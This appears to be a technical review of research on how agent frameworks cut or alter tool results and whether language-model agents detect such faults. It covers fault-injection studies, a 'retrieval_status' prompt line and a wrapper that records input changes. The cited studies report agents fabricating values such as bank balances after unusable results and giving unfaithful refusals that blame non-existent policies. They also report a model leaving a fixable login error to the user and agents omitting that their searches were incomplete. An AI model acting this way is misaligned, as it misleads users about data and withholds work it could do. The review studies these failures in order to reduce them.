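The test used designed cases, so it does not measure how often frameworks lose data in real use or whether the losses change a model's decisions. It also covered only particular software versions and the November 2025 revision of the standard. Microsoft has since documented a way to keep the complete result separate from the model's copy.

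### Cuts at a fixed length

Frameworks also cut long results, which can break data that reformatting would leave readable. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports on 720 runs of a deployed agent whose framework kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. The framework cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), and all of the cut results were malformed.

Whether a piece of data reached the model depended on its position in the tool result. Across 742 calls with shortened results, the model received one field 4.7% of the time and another 99.3% of the time. One real result had 128 records and 33,370 characters, so the limit removed 82% of it. In a simulation with results of different sizes, a row-aware rule kept every field at every size.

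In July 2026, Model Context Protocol added a label that marks a result as "complete" when the server needs no further input. The label describes the server's answer, so it remains correct even if the framework later removes most of the text and, like the error flag, does not reveal the cut.

A higher limit makes cuts rarer. In *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, 518 of 56,164 tool results (0.92%) contained a truncation notice. SWE-agent, the framework it discusses, allows 100,000 characters by default and has tools designed to return short results.

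### Whether agents notice a cut

*Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to seven online services. Long results were common. For example, 28% of requests for the code changes in a proposed update returned more than 8,000 tokens. The agents could request the next part of a shortened result, but the logs contain no such request. Petrova and colleagues have not verified this finding outside their own software.

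If agents read only the first part, the framework should put the most useful items there. Petrova and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit:

maximise Σ vᵢzᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B

Here vᵢ is the estimated value of item i, cᵢ is its length in tokens, and B is the limit. The variable zᵢ is 1 if the framework includes the item and 0 if it does not.

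Their simplest useful estimate compares the words in a file's path with those in the task. Suppose the task is "login form crash" and a file's path is auth/login_form.py. The task has three words, the path has four, and they share two, so the cosine similarity is 2 / √(3 × 4) ≈ 0.58. The path docs/index.md scores zero.

They tested several orderings on 500 programming tasks for which they knew the file that needed changing:

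| Order of the files | Correct file came first |
|---|---|
| Reversed | 2.6% |
| Random | 22.6% |
| Original order | 24.2% |
| Keywords plus four other signals, such as file age | 30.2% |
| Keywords | 35.0% |
| Keywords, or the original order if none match | 35.8% |

The original order is a useful fallback because in about 14% of tasks no path shared a word with the task, and without the fallback the method returned an empty list.

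Better ordering did not lead to better answers. Petrova and colleagues asked five models to pick the right file in 100 tasks where it was among the candidates. Keyword ordering put that file first in 70% to 72% of these tasks, up from 50% in the original order. The models' accuracy changed by −2.8 to +2.2 points, with no statistically significant change. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the file needs to be in the first part, but that its position within that part doesn't matter. The prompt weakens this evidence because it included an instruction to ignore the order and a statement that the right file was in the list. Search was a larger problem than ordering, since it missed the right file in 221 of the 500 tasks.

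Agents may have noticed the cuts even though they did not request a second part. An agent may already have what it needs, or it may run a narrower search instead of reading on. In the *TurnCost* data, agents narrowed their next request after 76.9% of the 468 cut notices that included advice, such as how to narrow the search, and after 44.0% of the 50 notices without advice. No agent repeated the same command.

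Agents therefore often acted on a cut without asking for the next part. The advice may not explain the whole difference, because notices with and without it may have appeared in different situations. All of these results carried a notice, so they do not show whether an agent would detect an unmarked cut. Testing that requires experiments with planted faults.

### The range of faults in MCP servers

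In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied bug reports from 279 software projects with MCP servers. Of the 407 reports related to MCP, they excluded 24 with an unclear cause and gave the other 383 a total of 419 labels, since some described several faults.

| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up tools and connecting them to the server | 133 | 32% |
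| Connecting the server to the agent's software | 120 | 29% |
| Installing and running the server | 115 | 27% |
| Documentation | 29 | 7% |
| General programming errors | 22 | 5% |

Many of these faults are hard to miss because they stop a server or tool from working, but others are less obvious. In five cases, a tool recorded an operation as successful although it did not have the intended effect. In two cases, information from one user session leaked into another. Some servers wrote log messages into the channel that carried their MCP messages, so the agent's software could not read the MCP messages.

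Only 18 labels (4%) concerned the handling of tool results. Seven were for results that were too large or badly divided, seven for mismatched formats, three for poor error reporting, and one for a security problem. Yet two-thirds of surveyed practitioners had encountered such faults, more than had encountered any other type. About 17% rated them critical.

The two figures measure different things. Bug reports cover problems that someone traced to a server and reported publicly, while a practitioner can encounter the same fault in many projects. The study also excluded faults that began outside the server's code, so it would miss the changes that Patodiya found in agent frameworks. Taraghi and colleagues collected more than 10,000 developers' email addresses for the survey but received only 41 valid responses, and people who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply.

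### Page counts

A server or framework can make a cut visible by stating how much is missing. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes a design in which every tool result gives the current page, the total number of pages, whether more remains, how many tokens the agent has left, and a hint, such as which function appears on the page. An agent can then decide whether to read on, and a program can check the page count without interpreting any prose.

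Sehgal and colleagues tested a prototype on eight real bugs. An agent with notes from an earlier session found the faulty file in 21 of 24 attempts, compared with 6 of 24 without notes. Only the notes differed between the two groups, so the result supports passing on notes but doesn't show whether page counts help. The responses to cut notices in *TurnCost* are more direct evidence that telling an agent about a cut can help, though those responses were to advice rather than page numbers.

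### Saving the full result

A framework can also save the whole result and give the model a short version. In *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026), the model receives a short output y unchanged, while a long one becomes

view(y) = head(y) + notice + tail(y)

The notice gives the full size and the location of the saved file. Keeping both ends helps because column names usually come at the start of a table and errors often come at the end of a test log.

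Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits* describes a similar feature in an agent framework. By default, the feature saves results of 10,000 characters or more and gives the model a preview, a reference to the saved copy and a tool for reading it. If saving fails, it shortens the result. Error messages always reach the model in full.

Saved files can still be hard to read. Pydantic's reading tool splits text into pages by line, but by default the framework saves structured data as one long line, so page 1 contains everything and page 2 is empty. Developers can fix this with a setting that puts each record on its own line.

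*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) describes a way to keep large tool results out of the context window. The tool stores the result and returns a short pointer, which the model passes to the next tool. This works when a program will process the data, but not when the model itself has to find something in it.

Saving tool results to files allows longer sessions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that combining summaries with saved files extended typical sessions from 15–20 turns to 30–40 before the context window overflowed. This measures the space saved and doesn't show whether the agent's work was correct.

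A direct test of accuracy was less favourable to saving results as files. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) had agents run a chemistry simulator and answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The simulator's reports could exceed 800,000 characters, so agents received them either shortened to a fixed length in the conversation or as a saved file with an outline. With saved files, agents calculated the correct value about as often but chose it as their answer less often. When GPT-5.2 continued the same simulations, its accuracy was 9.4 points lower with saved files than with shortened reports.

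In one rounding example, the report gave a pH of 2.751, but an output file that the agent had set up itself gave 2.75065. An agent that read only its own file might choose 2.750, because agents often cut off the extra digits when a value fell between two options. Telling agents only to round correctly had no effect.

Saving a result to a file does not guarantee that the agent will use it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may never open the file, may search it for the wrong term, or may load an excerpt without the decisive line. It recommends recording which parts the agent loads, which would let an engineer distinguish missing data from data the agent never read.

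### A clearer result format

In an August 22 blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that a server's developer cannot know which form of a result a client will show the model. The project plans to replace the present choice of forms with "one clear contract", which would let developers stop sending the same data twice as a precaution. The plan concerns the form of results, so a framework that shortens them later would still need to report the cut.

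In its roadmap, updated on November 16, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a redesign of tool results as one of its goals. It also questions an existing feature that lets servers mark content as meant for the user or the model, because most developers have not adopted it. The next version of the standard was planned for December 2026 but is now due on March 30, 2027. Proposals for that version must be final by mid-January, and the group responsible for the redesign was still forming in November. Model Context Protocol (2026) says it will move unfinished proposals to a later version instead of delaying the release.

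## Experiments on whether agents notice bad tool results

Logs like those in *TurnCost* rarely show whether an agent would notice a bad result that arrives without a warning, because nobody has marked which results were wrong. Researchers therefore use *fault injection*, in which they place software between the agent and its tools, alter a chosen result, and compare how the agent behaves with the altered result and with a correct one.

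Planted faults may come with an error message, leave a visibly unusable value, or replace the right value with a believable wrong one. The type of fault strongly affects how well agents cope.

### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems with the output of a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tended to copy the wrong answer and invent a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

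A short warning helped the weaker models most. When the prompt mentioned that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify its output, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%, while GPT-4's rose only from 86% to 89%. In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. Warnings and similar hints led the smaller models to reject many correct outputs in this test.

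The models rejected wrong answers more often when more of the characters had changed, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less. They rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the correct answer was above a million.

A model can check a calculator's result by doing the sum itself, but an agent that looks up a bank balance usually has no second way to check the result.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

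In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents in the middle of longer jobs. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, and involved simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. In each trial with a fault, Kraishan's software interfered with one tool call and let later calls work normally.

Kraishan tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3. The planned fault never occurred in 226 of the 1,920 trials, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool, so Kraishan analysed the other 1,694.

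Kraishan scored three stages separately:

- **Noticing:** the agent treated the result as a problem in what it wrote next. Another model judged this without knowing whether there had been a fault, and agreed with a human on 85.9% of 92 trials.
- **Replanning:** the agent's next action differed from the one that had failed.
- **Recovery:** the simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.

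| Fault | What the agent received | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool was unavailable | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | A message about an unknown argument | 91.2% |
| Corrupted value | A normal-looking result with wrong content | 58.8% |
| None | The correct result | 26.8% |

The corrupted results had the right format, but a number was 20% to 60% off, an item was missing from a list, or a field had a different value.

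Overall, agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors. The three rates were almost identical even though the errors called for different responses, such as retrying or finding another tool. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result.

The 58.8% looks less impressive given the last row of the table, which shows that agents also reported a problem after more than a quarter of sound results. They would therefore have questioned some of the corrupted values even if those had been correct.

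### Separating detection from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to raise the alarm. Its usual measure is the sensitivity

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, and a share of 84% gives about 1. An agent that questioned correct and faulty results at the same rate would have a d′ of 0, whatever that rate was.

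Kraishan does not calculate d′, but the published rates are enough to do so:

Explicit errors: z(0.913) − z(0.268) = 1.36 + 0.62 ≈ 1.98

Plausible wrong values: z(0.588) − z(0.268) = 0.22 + 0.62 ≈ 0.84

Under the standard assumptions behind d′, an agent that compared one sound result with one containing wrong values would pick out the corrupted one about 72% of the time, compared with 92% for an explicit error and 50% for guessing. These figures pool six models, and the 72% is imprecise. The 95% interval for the rate at which agents notice wrong values runs from 45.7% to 71.2%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 to 1.2 if the false alarm rate is exactly 26.8%.

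An operator could not use such remarks as an alarm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tool results are wrong. At Kraishan's rates, agents would question 59 of the wrong results and 2,653 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 2% of the results they questioned would be wrong.

### Reasoning models

Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often. Recovery was about the same. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen3, whose thinking version noticed 67.5% of faults, compared with 84.0% for the ordinary version.

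Kraishan suggests that extra thinking may help a model more with finding another course of action than with checking a value. The scoring could also contribute, because an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as not noticing. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

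Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that written reasoning did help. They ran four agents on tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and planted faults in 2,100 runs. These runs ended in a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported 17.3% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25.6% of the time without it. The rate was higher without reasoning for every model and every type of fault.

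Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared separate versions of a model, all instructed to work step by step. Writing down that a result looks incomplete may help any agent, even if a longer thinking phase adds little.

### What users hear when a tool returns nothing usable

Kraishan measured whether agents reacted to a fault, but an agent can react and still mislead its user. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) examined the agent's final answer in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional records in 16 areas, such as bank balances, stock levels and flight status. The model had to call a tool, which returned the same unusable result on every attempt.

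Suppose a user asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". Sethi and colleagues would sort the possible replies as follows:

| Label | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned an unreadable value, so no balance is available |
| Unfaithful refusal | Account balances are not something the assistant can access |
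| Hedged answer | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30 |

The refusal is unfaithful because the tool exists to look up balances. A reply that gave the balance as "#Zx!!" without a warning would also count as a fabrication. The *dishonest rate* is the share of replies that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals.

Sethi and colleagues excluded 336 cases from their main analysis because the question asked for something the tool was never meant to provide, so a model that refused for that reason would have been telling the truth. On the other 688 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly 14.10% of the time. Its prompt was modelled on those that companies use in deployed products and included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

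| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that stopped before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
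| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model was most often dishonest when something appeared in place of the answer. The 45.3% rate (39 of 86 replies) combines invented values with replies that simply repeated "[REDACTED]", which a user would recognise as a fault much more easily than a false balance.

Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, showed a similar pattern. The instruction to rely on the tool's value raised their fabrication rates by 6 to 17 points compared with a neutral prompt.

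Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included guidance on what the model should do when a tool fails. When they tested three of these prompts, the dishonest rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. The first two figures come from a simpler test without a live tool loop, so they are not directly comparable with the third.

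An earlier experiment found much more fabrication. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models empty, malformed or incomplete tool results with a success status, and classed 56.6% of the replies as fabrications. But these included replies such as "no transactions found" after an empty list. A working database would also return an empty list for an account without transactions, so the model may have had no way to tell that the result was wrong.

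Singh also found that safety instructions can hide a fault. With a line about privacy and data security in the prompt, 15 of 380 replies blamed a non-existent policy, compared with 1 of 396 without it. A user who receives such a reply has no reason to report a broken tool.

### The retrieval_status line

Sethi and colleagues then looked for an instruction that would prevent dishonest replies. The best one requires the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a separate line before its answer. The model has to choose FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value, and the instruction gives examples such as errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text.

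| Prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.10% |
| Original prompt plus an instruction to verify the result | 6.54% |
| Instruction to verify in place of the instruction to rely on the tool | 4.51% |
| Original prompt plus the status line | 0.87% |

The status line reduced dishonest replies from 97 to 6. It corrected 92 replies and made one worse. Sethi and colleagues argue that it worked because it gave the model an acceptable alternative to answering, which the instructions to verify did not. The list of examples may also have helped, since it covers most of the failure types in the test.

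The effect was smaller with the frameworks' own prompts. Adding the status line reduced the dishonest rate from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents. For CrewAI, it fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the subject areas reserved for the final test.

An app can read the status line without interpreting the rest of the reply. When the model wrote FAILED, its explanation was honest more than 99% of the time. When it omitted the line, it fabricated an answer nearly half the time, so an app should treat a missing line as a warning too.

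Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED after every call would have scored perfectly. The test therefore does not measure how often the instruction causes false alarms. Sun and colleagues had seen smaller models reject correct results after a warning, so the false alarm rate needs to be measured before anyone relies on the status line.

### Why checking helped in one experiment but not another

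In 480 of the trials, Kraishan also asked the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. This instruction did not improve detection; the agents noticed 59.6% of corrupted values with it and 60.6% without it.

This seems to conflict with Sethi and colleagues' finding that instructions to verify the result cut dishonest replies by more than half, even without the status line. The kind of fault most likely explains the difference. A model that looks again at a balance of "#Zx!!" can see from the result alone that it is unusable. In Kraishan's experiment, a balance of $1,000 might have become $1,300, which the agent can't catch without other information, such as an earlier balance or a list of payments.

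The experiments also used different models and measured different things, so this comparison is inconclusive. Kaynar and colleagues ran a better test because they gave the same agents several kinds of fault. They also tried instructing the agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. With this instruction, the share of runs with a fabricated answer fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission to read a file, but it did not fall when a tool returned only part of the data (38% before and 40% after).

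In one run with partial data, an agent received half of the rows in a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Its sum matched the rows it had received, so an instruction to be honest could not help. Kaynar and colleagues also tried adding a second model to monitor the agent and code to compare the agent's answers with the tool results. Together, these reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8%, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data.

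These results also explain why shortened data was the most harmful fault for Kaynar and colleagues but caused few dishonest replies for Sethi and colleagues. The cut in the bank-balance test removed the requested value, so the model could detect that it was missing, whereas the rows left in the sales table looked complete. Frameworks that cut long results can produce either situation.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that a warning can help a great deal when an error is visible. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, contains wrong results that common sense should catch, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking without a booking number. The longer prompt included a warning that tools might fail, instructions to consider whether results made sense, and permission to stop and report a failure. When a tool returned one such wrong result and then worked normally, Gemini 3.1 Pro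 completed 43.25% of tasks with this prompt and 6.75% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 5.75% to 27.75%, but MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve.

Ordinary software also has difficulty detecting plausible errors. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an automatic checker that caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, where it could apply rules, but only 6 of 27 faults in plausible text.

A warning helped with the broken calculator even though many of its wrong answers were plausible numbers, possibly because a language model can often do the arithmetic itself. So a warning can help if the model can detect that a value is unusable or can work out the correct one.

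### From noticing to recovery

Kraishan found that even without a fault, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. That figure is the baseline for recovery after a fault, which was 39.9% when a tool went missing and between 59% and 61% for the other faults, including corrupted values.

For corrupted values, the measure can overstate recovery because it compares the state of the simulated services, not what the agent told the user. An agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user has not changed the bank's records, so the run can still count as a recovery.

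ToolMaze measures recovery more directly. Each task has a known set of valid responses to a fault, such as repeating the call, switching to another tool, or stopping if no alternative exists. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models. The table gives the average share of faults they recovered from with the longer prompt.

| | Fault disappears after one call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
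| Wrong result without an error | 28% | 18% |

Repeating the call was enough to fix a temporary fault of either kind. The agents usually repeated it after an error message, but much less often after a wrong result. Permanent faults were harder even with an error message, because the agent had to find another way to do the task or recognise that there was none.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, studied noticing separately from the steps that follow. They gave ten models the same history up to each of 167 points in recorded e-commerce tasks. The next tool result was either correct, an explicit error, or plausible but wrong. In one example, a tool gave a viewer's main interest as "blockchain" instead of local sports, because one of the football videos the viewer had watched mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens.

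The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when a tool returned a correct result, 51% to 56% when it returned an explicit error, and 28% to 40% when it returned a wrong value. They noticed only 21% to 34% of the wrong values. This is lower than Kraishan's 58.8%, partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing only if it also acted on the problem.

Many agents that noticed a problem did not repeat the original call, although doing so would usually have returned the correct value. Agents that noticed and repeated the call completed 65.5% of tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed but did not repeat it. Some agents obtained the correct value but later abandoned it. One rebuilt the correct timestamps for a video and used them in its next call, but then changed its definition of the opening section and chose the wrong comment.

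Zhang and colleagues also tested an extra step in which the agent considered whether each result was trustworthy before using it. Unlike Kraishan's one-line instruction, this step led all three models tested to notice bad results more often. They also repeated the original call more often, but task completion rose only slightly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

### How far the results apply to newer models

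The exact rates from Kraishan and from Sethi and colleagues should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026, because both studies used older models. Kraishan's date from 2025 or earlier, and Sethi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 and gpt-oss models, which are mostly small. Newer models may well handle a value such as "#Zx!!" better, since the smaller models in that test had higher error rates.

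Plausible wrong values are more likely to remain a problem. Zhang and colleagues tested models much more capable than Kraishan's, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most wrong values, but only 33.6% of them. Kaynar and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4, the strongest of their four agents, fabricated an answer in 27.2% of runs with partial data. In ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in the size of open models was associated with a gain of 17.85 points on tasks without faults, but only 4.88 points in recovery.

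None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra on silent faults. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested it and four other OpenAI models on explicit errors. In one scenario, the agent's login had expired, and it could log in again with one of its own tools, using details from earlier in the conversation. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of trials when the error message gave only the cause, but in 6% when the message also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agent could not do. GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell from 76% to 58%.

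GPT-6 Astra had noticed the error. In 48 of the 68 trials without a repair, it left the problem to the user, for example by asking them to sign in, even though it had the login tool. Xu and Wu link this to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their newest models give more weight to written instructions. The status line might therefore also work well on these models, but Sethi and colleagues did not test it on them.

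The wording mattered even when the advice was correct. After the message "Wait before retrying", the five models recovered from a rate limit in 6% of trials on average, because most ended their turn without retrying. When the message named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88%.

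## Ways to make a degraded input visible to the model and the user

Agents usually react to an explicit error message but often miss a wrong or incomplete result that looks normal. A wrapper that shrinks a photo or cuts a list short could report this in an explicit message, because it made the change itself.

The proposed design is an *input record*, in which the wrapper lists how it changed each item before the model received it. Researchers have tested some parts of this design, but not the whole.

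### A record for one insurance claim

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company uses an AI agent after a storm. The handler uploads a customer's photo of a damaged roof and a 40-page scan of the customer's policy, then asks whether the policy covers the cracked tiles and how many other claims the company has received from the storm. The agent searches the claims database to answer the second question.

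The wrapper changes all three inputs. It shrinks the photo to fit a newer Claude model, which leaves 31% of the pixels. It passes on only the first 30 pages of the policy, because the company limits long files to save money. The search finds 312 claims, but the agent framework gives the model only the first 50.

| | Photo | Policy | Claims search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 4000 × 3000 pixels | 40 pages | 312 claims |
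| Checksum | 7c1e…a09b | e402…51d7 | 18fa…c3e6 |
| Operations | Shrunk | Kept pages 1–30 | Sorted by date, kept the first 50 |
| Delivered | 2212 × 1659 pixels | 30 pages, image size unknown | 50 claims |
| Left out | Fine detail | Pages 31–40 | 262 claims |
| How to fetch it | `crop_photo` | `read_pages` | `next_claims` |

The checksum lets an engineer confirm later which file the wrapper processed and run the same file through a reference pipeline. The last row works only if the wrapper keeps the original file.

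The wrapper should shrink the photo before sending it, as Anthropic recommends for work with coordinates, so that it has an exact copy of what the model receives. The optional error for oversized images would then expose any mistake in the calculation. The wrapper can't do this for a PDF because it doesn't control the size of the page images, so the record has to allow "unknown" as a value.

Each stage of the wrapper has to add its entry before it discards anything. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* points out that an ordinary log of an agent's run contains only what a tool delivered, so it doesn't show what was lost earlier.

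### What the model reads and what the user sees

The model doesn't need the whole table. It needs one line beside each item that lost something, for example:

> Claims search: 50 of 312 claims shown, oldest first. 262 are not shown. Do not estimate totals from this list. For more, call next_claims("search-1").

A notice that a tool's output may be incomplete has to come with the output itself. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a study of workplace agents, describes search tools that return at most five results. The tools' descriptions mention this limit, but a model that received five calendar events assumed there were no others.

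The handler would see a shorter notice in the app:

> The assistant has read pages 1–30 of this 40-page policy. **Read the other pages**

The app should write this notice directly from the record, because a model may not pass the information on. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark of searches that should find every relevant document, checked whether agents mentioned that their search might be incomplete. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, mentioned this in 16 of 200 runs, compared with 72 of 100 for Claude Opus 5.5.

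### Trials of notices to models

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested lines much like the one above, using a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, its tool returned 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. Jeffries gave three models the same results with either incomplete or fuller wording, such as "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Each figure in the table covers 120 answers.

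| Missing from the incomplete wording | Unsupported claims with incomplete wording | With fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| That the list was cut | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The fuller wording often included instructions as well as facts, so the test doesn't show how well the facts would work alone. The models also had to answer at once, without fetching more results.

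Labels on ID numbers barely helped. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and models kept giving a document's number when they needed a scan's number. Jeffries concludes that software has to check an ID's type. In the insurance example, `next_claims` should reject a policy number instead of relying on the model to read a label.

A second model that checks the answers would not replace the notice. Jeffries gave 30 false answers to three such checkers. All three accepted every answer when given the incomplete wording and rejected every answer when given the fuller wording.

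A vague warning may have little effect. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the passages that answered a question from a search index, then varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often, on average, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer.

| What the search tool returned | Declined to answer |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
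| Irrelevant passages with a warning of low confidence | 29.2% |
| Only the code NULL_RESULT | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, an explanation, and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The low-confidence warning most resembles the insurance design, because it accompanies content the model can still read. It may have failed because it contained no specific facts, whereas Jeffries's wording included the number of missing documents. The requests also differed between the two experiments, so this explanation is uncertain.

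Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the tool's messages. They declined to answer 1.4% of the questions when they received irrelevant passages and 3.2% when the tool returned the code and an explanation. An instruction in the system prompt raised the rate to 17.3%. The models often answered from memory, and they correctly answered 39% of the questions that the index could not answer. They could not know an insurer's private claims from memory, so they might respond differently to a notice about missing claims. Until someone tests this, the wrapper should put a specific line beside each item and also add a standing instruction to the system prompt telling the model to follow the wrapper's notices.

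The line should also list what the model can do next. *Outcome Monitors* added notices to tool results that broke a known rule, such as a negative price. Each notice named the broken rule and listed tools the agent could use instead. On tasks with planted faults, four models completed 28.1% with the notices and 10.9% without them. In a separate test, notices without the list of tools were no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points.

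None of these trials tested showing a notice to users. Google's engineers switched off data checks that raised too many alerts, so a claims handler might also stop reading notices that appear on every answer.

### Why the wrapper should report its own changes

An alternative would be to let the model decide when an input looks damaged, but Kraishan's agents questioned so many sound results that their remarks would be useless as an alarm. If a share p of inputs is corrupted, a detector catches a share h of those, and it has a false alarm rate f, the share of its alerts that are correct is

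p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 0.5% of 100,000 inputs are corrupted. The table compares Kraishan's agents (h = 58.8%, f = 26.8%) with the automatic checker in *Outcome Monitors* (h = 79.6%, f = 1.39%).

| | Kraishan's agents | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs caught, out of 500 | 294 | 398 |
| Sound inputs flagged, out of 99,500 | 26,666 | 1,383 |
| Alerts that are correct | 1.1% | 22% |

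This calculation is only illustrative, because each pair of rates comes from one experiment with planted faults and the 0.5% is an assumption. But the conclusion about the agents does not depend on the exact rates. Even if the agents caught 71.2% of wrong values and questioned 17.8% of sound results, the favourable ends of Kraishan's 95% intervals, only about 2% of their alerts would be correct.

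A wrapper that has cut a list from 312 claims to 50 doesn't have to detect the cut, because it made it. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a stronger model may misread a database tool's output less often, but it can't tell whether the output is complete if the output omits that information.

The wrapper's notices can still be unnecessary, since a shrunken photo may show everything needed to answer the question. Unnecessary notices can also do harm. *Outcome Monitors* tested its notices on 114 runs without planted faults and issued 16 false ones. Five tasks failed without the notices but succeeded with them, and another five did the reverse.

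### When to refuse, warn or proceed

| Response | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An item is missing or unreadable, the numbers in the record do not add up, or the agent is about to do something hard to undo with incomplete input | The agent tries to reject the claim without pages 31–40 |
| Warn | A known loss could affect the answer | The shrunken photo and the shortened list of claims |
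| Proceed and only log | The change is smaller than a limit the developer has tested | A page image shrinks from 1654 × 2339 pixels to 1624 × 2296 |

The wrapper usually can't determine which details a question needs, such as the exclusion for old roofs on page 34 of the policy. But it can detect when an agent that has not read the whole policy calls a tool that rejects claims. The strictest rule should therefore apply to actions, which software can recognise without interpreting the question. The agent could still describe the roof or answer other questions while it waits for the missing pages.

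The wrapper should base a refusal on a recorded fact rather than a suspicion. Chandradevan and colleagues also tested a strict AI judge that blocked search results it considered irrelevant. It blocked results for 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the question set, but also for 28% to 36% of the answerable ones.

The tools that fetch missing content need the same care. A search with many results usually returns a *cursor*, a code that marks where the next page begins. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed standard for communication between agents, requires a clear error if a cursor has expired. If the tool returned the first page again instead, the agent might mistake the same 50 claims for 50 new ones.

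### Test inputs with known answers

The record covers changes that the wrapper knows about. Developers can look for others by sending test requests whose correct answers they know.

| Test input | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random marker words at the start, at the end and at intervals in a long prompt | A cut, and roughly where it happened | Text lost between two markers that survive |
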